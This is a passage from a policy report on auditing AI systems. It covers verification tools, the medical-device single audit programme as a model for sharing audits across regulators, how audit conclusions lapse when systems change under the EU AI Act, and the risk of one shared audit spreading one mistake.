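| Trusted hardware | This model got this score on this test | The hardware maker | About 48 times a GPU's cost, for 8 billion parameters |
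| Zero-knowledge proof | This model produced this reply | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time, for 400 billion parameters |

### A proven result from the wrong test

If the résumé vendor had run its bias test inside trusted hardware, the attestation would prove that version 4.2 got an impact ratio of 0.825 on a dataset with a particular hash. The dataset would still be missing the 200 dropped applicants. If the vendor also kept the dataset secret, readers would be less likely to notice the omission than they were with the table of counts.

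None of these tools can show that the auditor chose the right test. A hash would have preserved Anthropic's staff survey exactly, even though one answer box ran from 0% to just under 50%. Much of what METR weighed in November was interviews, internal records and researchers' explanations of what the numbers meant, rather than calculations on a model. To check METR's judgment, a second qualified person would have to read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether the conclusion follows from it. A regulator's expert would be better for this than someone Anthropic picked, but Anthropic would then have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

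## Can one report serve several regulators and later versions of a system?

A company that sells the same AI system in five countries may have to satisfy five regulators, each with its own experts asking for confidential evidence. One audit that all five accepted would cost less and expose fewer secrets. Medical-device regulators already share audits this way and are the best working example for AI.

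### One audit for five countries

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit of a manufacturer's quality management system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Kenichi Ishibashi of Japan's device regulator reports in *Using MDSAP in reliance* (2026) that 15 auditing organisations carried out 31,426 of these audits between January 2018 and May 2025, with 7,357 sites taking part by the end. In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85% of respondents said the programme had reduced their on-site audits.

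Auditors follow the same plan everywhere. Lewandowski-Walker's *Introduction To The MDSAP*, a training course by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes seven processes, including design, purchasing and production, that auditors examine in a set order. What they learn about one process helps them choose what to examine in the next. For example, if a manufacturer's records show that its pumps keep leaking, the auditors can look for the design change or supplier responsible. They check the manufacturer against the international standard ISO 13485 and the extra rules of each member country where it sells, then write up the audit on a common form.

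The auditors grade each nonconformity from 1 to 5. Under the FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), the grade starts at 3 if the requirement directly affects a device's safety or performance, and at 1 if the effect is indirect. The auditors add a point for each of these:

- The manufacturer failed the same requirement in a recent audit.
- It had no written procedure for the requirement and also failed to carry it out.
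- It released a faulty device as a result.

GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), an earlier version by a group of regulators and manufacturers, includes a case in which a supplier changed a specification without proper control and the manufacturer shipped a faulty product. Control of suppliers directly affects safety, and auditors had cited the manufacturer for it before, so the grade is

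3 + 1 + 1 = 5

If the manufacturer had also lacked a written procedure, the total would have been 6, and the auditors would have recorded it as 5. The grade doesn't change when the manufacturer fixes the problem, so regulators can see how serious the problem was when the auditors found it.

The form has no overall grade because each regulator uses the results differently. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains the main uses. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate before it licenses any device above the lowest risk class. Brazil can accept an audit in place of its own inspection, but not from a manufacturer that failed its last Brazilian inspection. The FDA accepts the reports instead of routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem or needs to check that a manufacturer has corrected one.

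South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, also uses the reports. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, the Korean regulator Kang-hyun Kim said that Korea can replace its site visit with a review of documents, but still visits if the audit found a grade 5 nonconformity or at least two of grade 4. Under the FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022), auditors must warn the member regulators within five working days if they find a grade 5, more than two grade 4s, or signs of fraud or a threat to public health. Two grade 4s alone would therefore lead to a Korean site visit but not a warning. Regulators can use the same report and respond differently, as long as they agree on what the grades mean.

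### Why the regulators trust the auditors

The member regulators assess the auditing organisations directly and do not rely on the accreditation chain behind ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *MDSAP Assessment and Decision Process for the Recognition of an Auditing Organization* (2021), from IMDRF, the regulators' forum that designed the programme, describes yearly assessments over a three- or four-year cycle. Regulators visit each organisation's head office, grade its failings from 1 to 4, and can end its recognition.

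They also watch some of its audits. In a witnessed audit, the regulators' staff follow the auditors around a factory without helping, then judge the auditors rather than the factory. This tests skill better than a review of files, but it is weaker evidence of how auditors usually behave, because they will be careful when they know a regulator is watching.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Regulators can remove an auditor, which reduces the temptation to be lenient, but surprise rechecks of finished audits would better test whether auditors are lenient anyway.

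### What AI regulators would need

A company that sells AI for reading X-rays can already get an MDSAP audit if its software counts as a medical device. The audit covers the company's quality management, not how often the software misses a tumour. A similar programme for AI in general would need common criteria, common grades, and auditors whom every participating regulator trusts.

Common criteria will take time to develop. The EU's harmonised standards could supply some, but delays in preparing them contributed to the postponement of the EU's rules on high-risk AI. Mapping one set of requirements onto another is quicker. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a mapping between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI, and the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. An auditor can use a mapping to find evidence that serves both frameworks, but the mapping doesn't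 oblige regulators to accept that evidence.

Device regulators have also found mapping slow. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU, which observes MDSAP without being a member, was still mapping its device rules to the programme and drafting a single report template. The trade association asked manufacturers to let European officials watch combined audits to help them see where the two sets of rules differ in practice.

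The device grades could be adapted for AI. Failing to run a required bias test might start at 3, with one point added for a repeat failure and another if a biased version reached customers. But the added point would be the same whether the released version wrongly rejects 1% of applicants or 30%, so an AI report would need to give the measured error rate next to the grade.

Whether regulators can rely on a foreign auditor depends partly on the law. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessor established outside the EU may do a notified body's work only if the EU has an agreement with that country and the assessor meets the requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, favours mutual recognition of assessments.

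The United States would currently have little to offer in exchange. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do not require an outside audit, and the published terms of the White House accord do not provide for sending the auditors' findings to any regulator. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, but the impact ratios in those audits would cover little of what the AI Act requires on documentation and human oversight.

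Regulators could start by sharing facts instead of verdicts. A regulator that uses impact ratios would calculate 0.75 from the full counts for the invented résumé screener, and one that limits the gap between groups would calculate a gap of ten percentage points from the same counts. Each country could then add a short annex on its own requirements, as in MDSAP audits.

### When a conclusion expires

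A report that several regulators accept may be out of date within months if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and the changes that would require another review. If a condition fails, the conclusion should be downgraded automatically until somebody has reviewed it. A conclusion could also have an expiry date, in case nobody reports a change.

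They match the timing of checks to how fast things change:

| What changes | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture | A thorough assessment once or twice a year |
| At particular moments | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | A review triggered by the event |
| Constantly | Settings, the model's behaviour, how people use it | Automatic monitoring with alerts |

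Monitoring needs a threshold for deciding which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI. Auditors will spend their time on trivial alerts if it is too low and miss real deterioration if it is too high.

The version used as the baseline matters as much as the threshold for review. Suppose an audited screener has an impact ratio of 0.86, and each monthly update lowers it by 0.01. A rule requiring review when the ratio falls by more than 0.02 from the previous version would never trigger one, even though the ratio drops below 0.8 in the seventh month and reaches 0.74 after a year. Comparing each update with the audited version would trigger a review in the third month, when the ratio is still 0.83.

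### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The AI Act contains a legal version of this rule. A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification, and requires a new conformity assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes the case of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. A company that makes a substantial modification can become the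 system's legal provider and take on all of a provider's duties. CERRE is a European research centre, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.

Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings.
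- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

The answers depend heavily on what the first assessment covered, and CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define it. A provider could abuse this by planning for "periodic improvements" and then calling almost any update planned. A useful plan would set limits, such as retraining only on the same kind of data and releasing the retrained system only if the impact ratio stays above 0.8. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on the test.

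The test also works poorly for general-purpose assistants, which usually have no first assessment to compare with. If a developer gives an assistant the ability to plan and use outside tools, the assistant may end up doing high-risk work, such as ranking job candidates, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose.

Even a change that passes the legal test can invalidate another system's audit. In a hospital example from CERRE, one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor improves its ratings for elderly patients in an update it had planned for. If the update moves 80 of every 1,000 elderly patients from high to low risk, the second system will wait for worse vital signs before raising an alarm about those 80, although nobody has changed its software. Its auditors tested it with the old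 ratings, so the validity conditions in their report should have named the version of the first system.

The legal test determines whether the provider needs a new conformity assessment. A buyer also needs to know whether the old conclusion is still sound. A reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | Keep the conclusion if | Update it if | Withdraw it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The change was planned and the original tests give similar results | Results differ but still meet the criteria | The new version fails, or nobody has retested it |
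| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Only the tone changes, and a sample of tests agrees | The new wording affects something the auditors tested | It removes a safeguard that the conclusion relied on |
| Connected tools | The tool adds no important data or powers, like a calculator | The tool adds data, and new tests show acceptable results | The system can now take actions that nobody tested, such as rejecting applicants itself |
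| User population | The new users resemble those in the tests | The auditors test the new group and add the results | The system moves to a group or purpose that the audit excluded |
| Law | The audited requirements stay the same | The auditors can compare the old evidence with the new limit | The law requires evidence that the auditors never collected |

Withdrawing a conclusion means nobody should apply it to the changed system. It may still be correct about the old system, which matters if a court later has to decide whether an earlier decision was lawful.

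### One report can spread one mistake

The strongest objection to shared reports is that every regulator inherits the same auditor's errors. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If five regulators each do their own audit and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five rely on one audit, the chance is still 10%.

The real difference is smaller, because separate inspectors often read the same documents and make the same mistakes, and few regulators can afford to inspect every supplier worldwide. But a great deal can depend on shared audits. Manufacturers in MDSAP accounted for 37% of the device lines imported into the United States in 2025, according to figures Lewandowski-Walker presented at the same workshop as Ishibashi. The regulators also recognise auditing organisations jointly, so misjudging one affects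 them all.

The member regulators limit this risk by keeping their own powers to inspect. The FDA can also ask an auditing organisation to follow up a whistleblower's complaint. But most of these checks begin with a warning sign, and a fault the auditor missed may not produce one until somebody is hurt. AI regulators that share reports should therefore recheck some of them at random, using a different team.

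As in Gujarat, random rechecks are more likely to expose an auditor who often gets things wrong than to catch a single bad report. When they expose such an auditor, regulators should reopen that auditor's other reports. This is practical only if there are enough other auditors to take over the work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool.

Regulators could also divide the rechecks among themselves. If a report rests on 20 important claims, five regulators could each reperform the tests behind a different four. Together they would check every claim, and each would do a fifth of the work.
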